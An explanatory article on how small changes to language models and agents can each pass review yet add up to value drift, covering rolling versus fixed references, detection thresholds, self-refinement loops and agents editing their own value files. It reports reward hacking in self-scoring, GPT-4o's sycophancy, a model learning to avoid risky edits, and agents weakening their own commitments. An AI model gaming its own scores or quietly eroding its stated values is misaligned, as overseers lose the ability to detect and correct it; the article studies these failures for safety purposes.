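# Incremental value drift that stays below per-step detection thresholds

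## How many small changes can pass every check and still add up

Value drift is a change over time in what a system tends to favour, refuse or protect, which nobody decided on as a whole. Much of the current work on it concerns language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Developers train these models further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and keep changing them after release. The models increasingly help make these changes. A model may rewrite its own drafts, edit the written statement of what it should value, or train on its own answers. Each change is usually small, and a person or a program reviews it. Yet a long run of small changes can pass every review and still leave the system far from where it began.

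Nobody can measure a model's values directly, so researchers measure its disposition, meaning its stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives refusing dangerous requests and accepting shutdown as examples. Kaplan points out that asking the model about itself is no use, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the answer. Researchers can instead read the model's internal activity, which requires access that outsiders rarely have, or give it test prompts and score the replies. A common score is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out.

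A per-step check reviews one change at a time and accepts or rejects it. It compares the new version with an earlier one and raises an alarm when the measured change reaches a set threshold. The result depends heavily on which earlier version the reviewer picks. This can be a rolling reference, which is the version just before the new one, or a fixed reference, which is the same version every time, usually the original. Anyone who ships updates often will tend to prefer a rolling reference, because they need to know whether today's version is worse than yesterday's.

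### Three ways for a harmful step to pass

A harmful step can pass a check because the loss it causes is smaller than the tolerance, which is the loss the reviewer has agreed to accept. Reviewers need some tolerance because an update that improves a model in one respect often makes it slightly worse in another, and a rule against any loss would block many useful updates. But if the tolerance resets at each step, it doesn't limit the total loss over many steps.

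Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. A company shows that its new drug is at most slightly worse than the current one, the new drug becomes the standard, and the next drug only has to match that weaker standard. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies the idea to medical software that keeps changing after a regulator has approved it. Under the paper's rule, a new version is acceptable if none of its accuracy measures falls more than a margin ε below the reference and at least one rises.

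They then simulated a manufacturer whose diagnostic software slowly gets worse. They measured its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The margin was 5 percentage points. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. The rule allows each step, but every two steps lower both measures by 1.25 points. Ten steps would leave the software 6.25 points worse on each, which is outside the margin. With a rolling reference, bio-creep occurred consistently, and the final version was significantly worse than the original on both measures.

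Better measurement would not have prevented this, because the problem is logical. Version B may be an acceptable successor to A, and C an acceptable successor to B, even though C is not an acceptable successor to A. The problem remains unless the margin of change allowed at each step is zero.

Even a reviewer who tolerates no change can reject only the changes a test detects. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and the AI model that often scores the answers also makes mistakes, so two measurements of an unchanged model rarely agree exactly. The smallest detectable shift is the least change that a test of a given size can reliably distinguish from this chance variation, and a smaller step can pass unnoticed. Kaplan imagines a study that reports a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks whether anything changed at all. When a study reports no change,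 readers can similarly ask how large a change it could have missed.

The effect of a small test depends on where the burden of proof lies. Feng and colleagues require the manufacturer to show that the new version lies within the margin, so a small test tends to block updates, including good ones. If a check instead approves every update unless it finds a significant loss, a smaller test lets more updates through.

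A large change can also pass every check if no test measures what it changes. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from behaviour tests generally looked good, as did those from a trial with a small number of users, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour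 was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had reacted well.

Because this was a single release, it is evidence about how changes combine, not about slow accumulation. It does show that a bigger test of the same kind would not have helped. An average can hide drift in one direction just as well as a missing test can. In a preliminary run across seven dimensions of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, while the overall score did not change. A benchmark's time limit can also hide drift. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that updates can each raise the time-limited score while the true score falls.

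### How the steps add up

Whether small undetected steps matter depends on their directions. If every step points the same way, the total change is the step size times the number of steps, so twenty steps of 0.3 percentage points make 6 points. Steady pressure, such as a reward that slightly favours agreeable answers in every round, produces this pattern.

If each step is as likely to go up as down, most of the movement cancels. When the steps are independent, their variances add, so the typical distance from the start after n steps of size d is d × √n. Twenty random steps of 0.3 points typically end about 1.3 points from the start, and it would take 400 such steps to get 6 points away.

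A real loop may well combine random and steady drift, and then a short trial can mislead. Suppose each step has a random part of 0.3 points and a steady part of only 0.03. After 20 steps the steady part has contributed 0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from random movement of about 1.3. After 100 steps each part contributes about 3 points, and beyond that the steady part dominates, even though the individual steps are the same size as before.

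Other loops level off as they approach a resting point. Suppose a loop starts 3 points from its resting point and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The first step is again 0.3 points, but twenty steps cover only 2.6, and the total never exceeds 3. A model that keeps polishing the same text might behave like this as it runs out of things to change. Levelling off limits the drift, but the resting point may still be one that nobody would have chosen.

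Drift can also accelerate. Quintin Pope, describing work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler on AI systems that help train their successors, imagines a model with a slight bias against a demographic group. The model cleans the next model's training data by removing texts it judges implausible, and its bias affects which texts it removes. The next model learns from this skewed data, becomes more biased, and skews the data for its own successor further. If a compliance rate grew this way, by 7.2% of its current value each round, it would rise from 2% to about 8% in twenty rounds, but the first step would be only 0.14 percentage points. Pope compares the general problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material degrades older skills. In both, many "locally appropriate updates" add up to a fault in the system as a whole.

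The size of one step therefore reveals little about the total drift, and existing measurements show more than one pattern. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026, *SAHOO*) took a language model through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks and tracked how far its output moved. On average, the drift rose early and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle, but the trend was flat or downward on 121 tasks and upward on 68. The form of growth has to be measured for each loop, and a loop that levels off on one kind of task may keep drifting on another.

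### Twenty rounds with 500 requests

Suppose a developer retrains a model in rounds and tests each version on 500 harmful requests. The original model complies with 2% of them, or 10 requests. Each round raises the underlying compliance rate by 0.3 percentage points, which is one or two more requests. After 20 rounds the rate is 8%, or 40 requests.

The developer's check uses a rolling reference. It raises an alarm when compliance has risen by more than three standard errors since the previous version. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measurement, and three of them is the traditional alarm line on control charts, which Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Labs in the 1920s to watch over manufacturing. For two independent sets of 500 answers with true rates p and q, the standard error of the difference is

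√( p(1 − p)/500 + q(1 − q)/500 ).

With both rates at 2%, the standard error is 0.89 points and the alarm line is about 2.7 points, nine times the size of the actual step. Chance variation also grows as compliance increases, so the alarm line rises during the drift, reaching 5.1 points by round 20. The table gives the expected change, measured in standard errors, first against the previous version and then against the original.

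| Round | Compliance rate | Change since previous version (standard errors) | Change since original (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.26 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.22 | 2.59 |
| 15 | 6.5% | 0.19 | 3.55 |
| 20 | 8.0% | 0.18 | 4.39 |

A developer who reads these results one at a time has no reason to worry. The chance of an alarm is at most 0.4% in any one round. Over all 20 rounds, the chance of at least one alarm is between 5% and 6%, compared with just under 3% for a model that does not change. In more than a third of the rounds, the newer version will appear to comply less often than the older one.

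Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. At one standard error, an unchanged model would set off about three false alarms in 20 rounds and the drifting model would set off about four alarms, which is too small a difference to act on. A larger test would work, but the developer would need roughly 42,000 requests per version for a single 0.3-point step to equal three standard errors. With 500 requests, compliance would have to jump from 2% to about 7% in one step for the check to have an 80% chance of catching it.

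Suppose the developer compares version 20 with the original once, using the same 500 answers from each. The expected difference is 6 points, with a standard error of 1.37 points, so the rise is about 4.4 standard errors. Such a comparison would cross the three-standard-error line about nine times in ten. If the developer compared each new version with the original, the expected difference would first pass that line at round 13, with compliance at 5.9%. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations from round to round, also addresses this weakness of checking one round at a time.

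These figures assume that all answers are independent and count only the chance variation in the answers. Giving both versions the same requests and comparing their replies one by one would usually reduce the noise, and an unreliable scorer would add to it. In either case, the rolling comparison still discards the accumulated distance after every round, while the fixed one keeps it.

A fixed reference also has a weakness. Feng and colleagues ran another simulation in which the software improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. The policy that compared every version with the original did worst, performing much like a policy of approving everything, because software that has improved well beyond the original can lose most of its gains and still look acceptable beside it. The rolling reference achieved the highest average performance. The policies that guarded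 against bio-creep in the simulation of steady decline were stricter than either, requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions. For a tendency that should not change, such as refusing harmful requests, the original is the more natural reference, and a developer can combine it with a drift budget, a limit set in advance on the total change over all steps.

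Each of these comparisons requires someone to have kept the old versions, or at least a record of what changed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. According to the paper, a record of one update describes a single change, and a sequence of records, including how each update was selected, is needed to show whether individual choices accumulate into drift.

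### More steps and less attention for each

Twenty rounds of updates used to take years. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the sycophancy episode, and at that pace twenty would take four years. People had time to try each update by hand, and some at OpenAI did notice that something felt wrong.

Loops of self-revision and self-training remove that pause, because the system supplies the material for its next change. Kaplan notes that training pipelines increasingly train models on their own filtered outputs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the AI coding company Cursor, describes one such loop. It collects users' reactions to the current version of the company's Composer model, turns them into rewards, retrains the model and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. At that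 rate, 20 rounds take about four days. Before each release, the team runs automatic tests to make sure that the new version shows "no significant regressions".

In the same loop, Composer gradually learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but the team caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Asking a question before a risky edit is often right, so a reviewer who looked at replies one at a time could easily have approved them all.

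Developers now rely heavily on AI systems to build new ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* also gives the company's oversight figures. Automated monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August, and a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. These figures cover research and engineering in general, not only changes to a model's disposition, and a human still supervises the work that Claude leads. But the number of steps is growing much faster than the number of people available to review them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read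 code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code before they take effect.

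## When a model repeatedly critiques and revises its own text

A language model can write a draft, list its faults and revise it to try to fix them. The same model then scores the revision. In the strictest form of this loop, the revision replaces the draft only if it scores higher. The loop changes the text but not the model's weights, which are the parameters set by training.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a loop of this kind. Its acceptance test is a per-step check with a rolling reference, because it compares each revision with the last accepted version rather than the first draft. The models in these experiments saw only the latest text and the latest feedback, so they could not have compared later revisions with the first draft.

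Unlike the rule for medical software, this check has no tolerance, so any revision that scores lower fails. If the judge gave every text its correct score, a chain of accepted revisions could only get better. But judges make errors. Write the score of a text as q + e, where q is its real quality and e is the judge's error. A revision passes if

Δq + Δe > 0,

so a loss of quality passes whenever the judge's error grows by more than the loss. The same condition holds for the whole chain, over which quality can fall by almost as much as the error has grown. Comparing the last score with the first would not expose this, because the loop guarantees that the last score is at least as high. The reviewer needs a different judge as well as a fixed reference.

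Random scoring errors alone push up the score of the version that is kept. Suppose a model writes ten revisions that are all exactly as good as the draft, and scores all eleven versions with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. The loop keeps the version with the highest score, which is on average about 4.8 points too high. Any systematic preference in the scoring, for instance for familiar phrasing, adds to this error.

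Some loops also use a rolling reference to decide when to stop. In one method from *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a test of moral reasoning, a model judges whether a behaviour is acceptable, criticises its answer and answers again. The loop ends when successive answers and their stated confidence agree to within 0.1, or after three rounds. The rule does not limit how far answers can move from the first one, although three rounds leave little room for drift.

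### Where repeated rewriting takes a text

The effect of rewriting is easiest to see when no judge evaluates the text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) borrowed a design that psychologists have used since the 1930s to study how stories change in retelling. Each player in the chain was a fresh copy of the same language model, which received the previous player's text and a fixed instruction. Only the first player saw the original, and every output went to the next player.

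The experiment covered six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. With 20 starting texts, five chains for each and 50 steps per chain, this made 1,800 chains. At every step the team measured four properties:

- toxicity, the probability that a classifier assigns to the text being rude or disrespectful
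- positivity, a score for how favourable the wording is
- difficulty, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs
- length in characters

They then compared the texts after one step with the texts after many. In most combinations of model, task and property, the difference became statistically clear as the chain went on. A bias too small to matter in one output could move a text a long way over 50 outputs. For example, a text's difficulty hardly changed when a model processed it once, but it changed dramatically over a chain.

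Perez and colleagues describe the direction of this movement with attractors, which are values towards which texts move from many different starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final value = a + s × initial value.

If the slope s is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain moves the text towards the value a/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose a = 4 and s = 0.2 for difficulty. A text that starts at 15 is at 7 after one chain and 5.4 after two, and then approaches 5. A text that starts at 2 rises towards 5.

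Every combination had an attractor in this sense, so it is more useful to compare their strength. Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing the weakest, which suggests that the more freedom an instruction leaves, the more the model's own tendencies determine the result. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to nearly zero, a drift developers would welcome. Texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 but longer with GPT-4o-mini.

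Testing only single outputs can also rank models wrongly for use in long chains. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic texts than Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

The facts in a text can drift too. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times, using 150 documents from each of three collections. A separate model checked which of the original facts survived. One news story originally described a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. After two round trips through Thai, the story was still nearly correct. After ten, it described a bus being fined, and after 100, a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision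 with a rock.

The intermediate language made a large difference. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost facts about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. The steepest loss came in chains that passed through four languages and mixed two models. Their factuality score, where 1 means every fact is right, fell to 0.054 by the tenth round and 0.04 by the hundredth. Nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds, so a reviewer who began checking at round ten would have found a fairly stable text.

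Mohamed and colleagues tested two measures on 30 documents with a single small model, and both reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. The first was lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. With the temperature near zero, factuality slipped a little in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The second was a more restrictive prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) notes that telling each player to be as accurate as possible may make the text look more stable than it would be in ordinary use.

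Low temperature limits drift by keeping the text to a few sentences. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that models which always choose the most likely next word soon repeat one sentence or alternate between a few. One model switched endlessly between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". A rolling reference, which compares each sentence with the previous one, registers a change in every round of that chain, although the text never differs from its starting point by more than a word. When words were chosen more randomly, between 66% and 76% of GPT-4o-mini's chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 of 500 rounds. Geng and colleagues therefore define their measures of drift in two forms, one against the previous sentence and one against the first.

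A newer model shows the same convergence in properties closer to values. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100-step chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each copy to share the important parts of a text with the next. Ten passages about artificial sweeteners made the same factual claims, but their initial certainty ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. All ten converged on about 4.4.

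Another text set out three views on how much access organisations should have to personal data, and stated that each involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, the texts kept an average of 0.91 of the three views, and 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. Most of the lost views disappeared within 20 steps. The models turned a disagreement between people into a neutral-sounding framework and hardly took sides. An instruction to pass on the important parts encourages some cutting, but cutting alone does not explain why cautious passages became more certain. Human readers rated the final texts as more credible and polished than the originals, so a reviewer who saw only the final text might well have approved it.

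### When only the model's own score improves

Adding a judge may not prevent this kind of drift, because the judge may share the writer's tendencies. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied this with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Over five rounds, every rewritten essay became the next draft, so the scores guided the revisions but didn't block any.

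The team varied how many earlier rounds the two copies could see, which gave 92 chains each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three human annotators then graded each essay with the same scoring guide. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay, so none could compare a version with the one before it.

With GPT-3.5, the model's essay scores started close to those of the human annotators. The model then scored the revised essays much higher than the annotators did, and in the last round the annotators' scores fell. The model and the annotators agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better, and it happened without any training.

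When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays one at a time, without the conversation history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores also shrank to statistical insignificance when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Shared history apparently led both copies of the model to misread the scoring guide in the same way. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but the human scores for its later essays rose too, so a stronger model reduced the problem in this experiment.

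Xu and colleagues had six models revise their own answers to translation, writing and mathematics tasks for up to ten rounds, accepting a revision only if the model's own score improved. Translations could lose up to 25 points for errors. The table shows how many points higher three of the models scored their Yoruba-to-English translations than a human rater did.

| Model | Overrating before revision | Overrating after ten rounds | Increase |
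|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 2.3 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in translation quality for any of the three models. GPT-3.5's smaller increase is not evidence of better judgement, because it started so high that it had little room to rise. The human scores come from one graduate student who rated samples of 50 translations, but an automatic measure that compares each translation with a correct one gave the same result.

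One example from the study shows how a model can approve a revision that improves nothing. GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats, and both GPT-4 and the human rater took off 11 points. GPT-4 then changed "At this point" to "Currently" and later to "Presently", and made similar changes elsewhere, but kept the four rats. After two revisions GPT-4 found no errors, while the human rater still took off 11 points.

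The revised translations did become more fluent, according to a separate automatic measure, although the model had not been instructed to improve fluency. Xu and colleagues also found that selection alone can inflate the scores. They had a model write several translations of a sentence and pick the best by its own score, without revising any of them. As the number of candidates rose from one to 32, LLaMA2-7B's overrating rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points.

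Outside feedback helped. A separate program with access to a correct translation marked the models' errors and how serious they were, without giving the corrections. The translations then improved from round to round, and the sentence about the mice went from losing 11 points to losing one in two revisions. Size also helped, as the largest LLaMA2 model's overrating levelled off after the fifth round while the two smaller models' overrating kept growing.

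### The same loop with newer models

Some models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also gain little from revising their own answers. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Another model graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five rounds of revision without help, most models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3, GPT-5 reached 29.1, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1.

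When the researchers told the models which points they had missed, most of the larger ones scored above 90 by the fifth round. That feedback is close to an answer key, but it shows that the models could fix their answers once they knew what was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its own answers on some competition mathematics, so the result depends on whether a model can recognise its errors. All of these models now have successors. The benchmark also measures the quality of the answers, not how the models would have scored them.

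*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) bears more directly on self-judgement. Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong, and then repair the definition. Drucker and Mahowald had language models do this repeatedly for 20 concepts, several of them moral, such as lying, cheating and forgiving. Every counterexample led to a repair, whether or not the counterexample was sound.

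Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles and then judged a sample of 60 of its own counterexamples. It accepted 60% of them, while five human raters with training in philosophy or linguistics accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 cases where a rater disagreed with the model, the rater rejected a counterexample that the model had accepted.

In longer chains of 50 rounds, which mixed three other models, the definitions became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, according to Opus 4.5. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, but every counterexample, valid or not, still triggered a repair, so most of the later repairs addressed faults that did not exist. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Showing the models the full history of the chain made no difference.

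### Repeated revision of moral judgements

Repeated revision can also move a text in a direction that people want. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Zephyr-7B, to revise its answers under a general instruction to avoid harmful or biased content. Its answers became less toxic, levelling off after about six rounds on average. On a test of social stereotypes, the model reached its best result in the first round and stayed there.

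When the researchers told the model to be immoral instead of moral, its internal activity moved towards toxicity and settled there. Immoral instructions inserted in rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral chain took effect immediately, so the earlier moral rounds gave no protection.

Larger models often switch ethical frameworks from one reasoning step to the next. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the reasoning of GPT-5 and two other models into four steps and labels each with its main ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. On average, the framework changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time. Yet more reasoning does not seem to change the outcome much. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models answered moral questions with and without extended reasoning. The share of answers under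 each framework changed by at most 5 percentage points, in different directions for different models.

The two studies measured different things, but they suggest large random steps and a small net change, a mixture that can hide steady drift.

Verdicts move more when the criticism comes from another model. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas for up to four rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its first verdict in 34.1% of dilemmas, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 33.3%. None of these experiments on moral judgement ran for more than ten rounds. Chains of 50 or 100 rounds, like those for news stories, would give a slow shift in one direction more time to show.

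A model that ends far from its first answer may have corrected a mistake. The philosopher John Rawls described moral thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) applies this idea to language models and links greater coherence with greater accuracy and truthfulness.

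A bad set of judgements can also be coherent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model that learned from its own scores for moral arguments. Afterwards, changing the order of the options changed its verdicts in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its tendency to side with whichever party told the story hardly changed, going from 45.3% to 44.0%. A loop that checks only whether its judgements agree with one another would have scored this as progress.

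### What remains after the chain ends

None of the rewriting chains changed the model that produced them, so the model would have had the same tendencies if the researchers had started again from the same first draft. An attractor is a sign of a stable disposition, because a fixed tendency acts on the text at every step and its effects add up. Lee et al. (2026), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found similar stability when they asked models to play many different people. The answers stayed skewed in the same direction, especially on avoiding harm and on fairness.

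Removing the insults from one text does not make a model less inclined to write them. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* that moral self-correction works only superficially and relies on shortcuts in how the text is phrased.

Long chains could still help measure dispositions. Perez and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions, and found that fine-tuning moved some attractors and strengthened others. A developer could run the same chains on each new version and look for attractors that have moved. Because a chain adds up small tendencies, it might reveal a difference that single outputs are too noisy to show. None of these studies tested chains for this purpose.

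The shift outlasts the chain of revisions if someone stores the result and the model reads it again. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation from one round of refinement may spoil one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a stored prompt to win more approvals from an AI judge, which made the system phrase every explanation in terms the judge tended to approve. According to Wahi, the share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change. Developers can read a stored prompt and restore an earlier version. If they train the model on its revised texts instead, the change passes into the weights, where it is much harder to find.

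## When an agent edits the written statement of its own values

Some AI agents keep a written description of who they are, what they value and what they refuse to do. They read it at the start of each session and may be free to edit it. An agent that approves a slightly weaker commitment may then judge the next edit by that weaker commitment, whereas a regulator who approves a slightly worse drug still cares about patients as much as before.

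### Each edit can change the editor

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander explains the problem with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. After each pill, he gets the same offer.

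Gandhi might plan to stop after five pills, because he trusts himself to stay peaceful at 95% of his original pacifism but no lower. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, so he minds a little less. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing five more points, the second version goes down to 90%, the third to 85%, and the twentieth to zero.

Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but he would be giving up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that Gandhi instead set a limit in advance. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as a special dividing line.

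The friend is useful because the limit holds only if the later Gandhi cannot cancel it. At 95%, Gandhi would like to move the fence and would happily swear a new oath at 90%. A fixed reference alone would not stop him, because he could compare himself with the original Gandhi, see exactly how far he had moved, and not mind.

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018), a forum post, applies the story to an AI system that improves itself. It writes A[t] for the agent after t rounds of changes and X[t] for the strength of one of its commitments. The original agent, A[0], expects to perform better with a weaker commitment, and is sure that 95% of the original strength is still safe. It makes that cut. A[1] then reasons in the same way from its own starting point and accepts 95% of X[1], which is 90.25% of X[0]. A[0] would not have agreed to that. If every later version follows the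 same rule, then

X[t] = 0.95^t × X[0].

| Round | Commitment left | Cut since previous version | Cut since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 5% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 5% | 64.2% |

This arithmetic assumes only that each version is willing to weaken the commitment to 95% of its current strength. The post's definition of a Schelling shift adds that the agent fails to foresee that weakening a commitment will make its next version more willing to weaken it again, so the cuts themselves could grow. If the acceptable cut rose by a tenth each round, from 5% to 5.5% and so on, ten rounds would leave 43% of the commitment instead of 60%.

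Neither assumption has to be true. An agent might give up a little caution and still respect A[0]'s line, for instance because it also values staying close to its original design. The decline would then stop at 95%. One reader of the post objected that almost any AI system would want to avoid value drift, because a successor with different values would no longer pursue its current goals. The post's author replied that a system of roughly human intelligence could sincerely but wrongly judge a small cut in caution to be safe. Another reader thought some drift might be legitimate, because an agent may change one value to make it consistent with the others.

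According to the post, the shift also may not follow immediately. A cut in one round might affect a decision ten rounds later, when the agent has become more capable and reasons differently. A rule against weakening the same commitment twice in a row would therefore not be enough.

### Agents with an editable identity file

Some agents already have this kind of access to their own description. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent framework that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025. OpenClaw keeps an agent's identity in ordinary text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's character, IDENTITY.md describes how it appears to others, and MEMORY.md holds a compressed history, which the agent often writes itself.

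The default SOUL.md, which appears in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), tells the agent to have opinions, be careful with emails and other public actions, and remember that it is a guest in someone's life. OpenClaw puts this text into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) at the start of each session and gives it high priority.

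An edit to the file that states an agent's values can change the agent's behaviour in the next session, without any training. The edit could come from the agent, its owner, a subagent it created, or an attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read, and the changed text does not show which of them wanted it.

Some developers limit which parts of itself an agent can change. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its own code and prompts. It has an editable identity profile and a separate constitution. The owner chooses among three settings. The strictest blocks all edits to the agent's own files, the middle one protects the files that govern it, and the loosest allows edits to those files after review. One instance, called Hope, had been running for 161 days by August 2026. People can suggest changes, but Hope decides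 which to pursue.

Hope's spending limit lies outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools, so it works like the possessions in the hands of Gandhi's friend. For edits to the agent's files, a panel of AI reviewers compares each proposed version with the current one and can block the change. Because the current version already includes every earlier approved edit, this check does not limit the total change.

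### What models keep and what they drop

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models wrote their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. A model could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. The instructions either set no goal, asked the model to make itself happier, or asked it to become better. Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54. Most runs could continue for up to 20 versions, and Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

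Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted a value directed at deception, power or harm, so the results do not look like Gandhi's steady decline. But individual values did disappear. Stroganov searched every version for words related to honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one of these four was present in one version and missing from a later one.

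A value that disappears from an agent's written statement may still guide its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but the model may have stayed just as helpful because its training also shapes its behaviour. GPT-4o changed its description of itself more fundamentally when it tried to become happier. In an early version, it said that, as an AI, it did not experience emotions as humans do. By the tenth version, it had removed every reference to being an AI, and the last version read like a wellness philosophy for people.

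The models also differed in how strictly they checked their own edits. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its drafts and usually stopped within three versions. When the goal was to become better, the models wrote 631 notes explaining their tests and decisions. None of the notes mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, and no model repeated a test to check.

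Stroganov then checked a sample of these edits by generating answers to the same question under the old and new prompts. The model judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced it. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was switched. GPT-5.1 preferred the new prompt's answer in three comparisons and the old prompt's in eight, so it had often accepted edits that made its answers worse. GPT-4o showed no reliable preference in any of its 20 comparisons.

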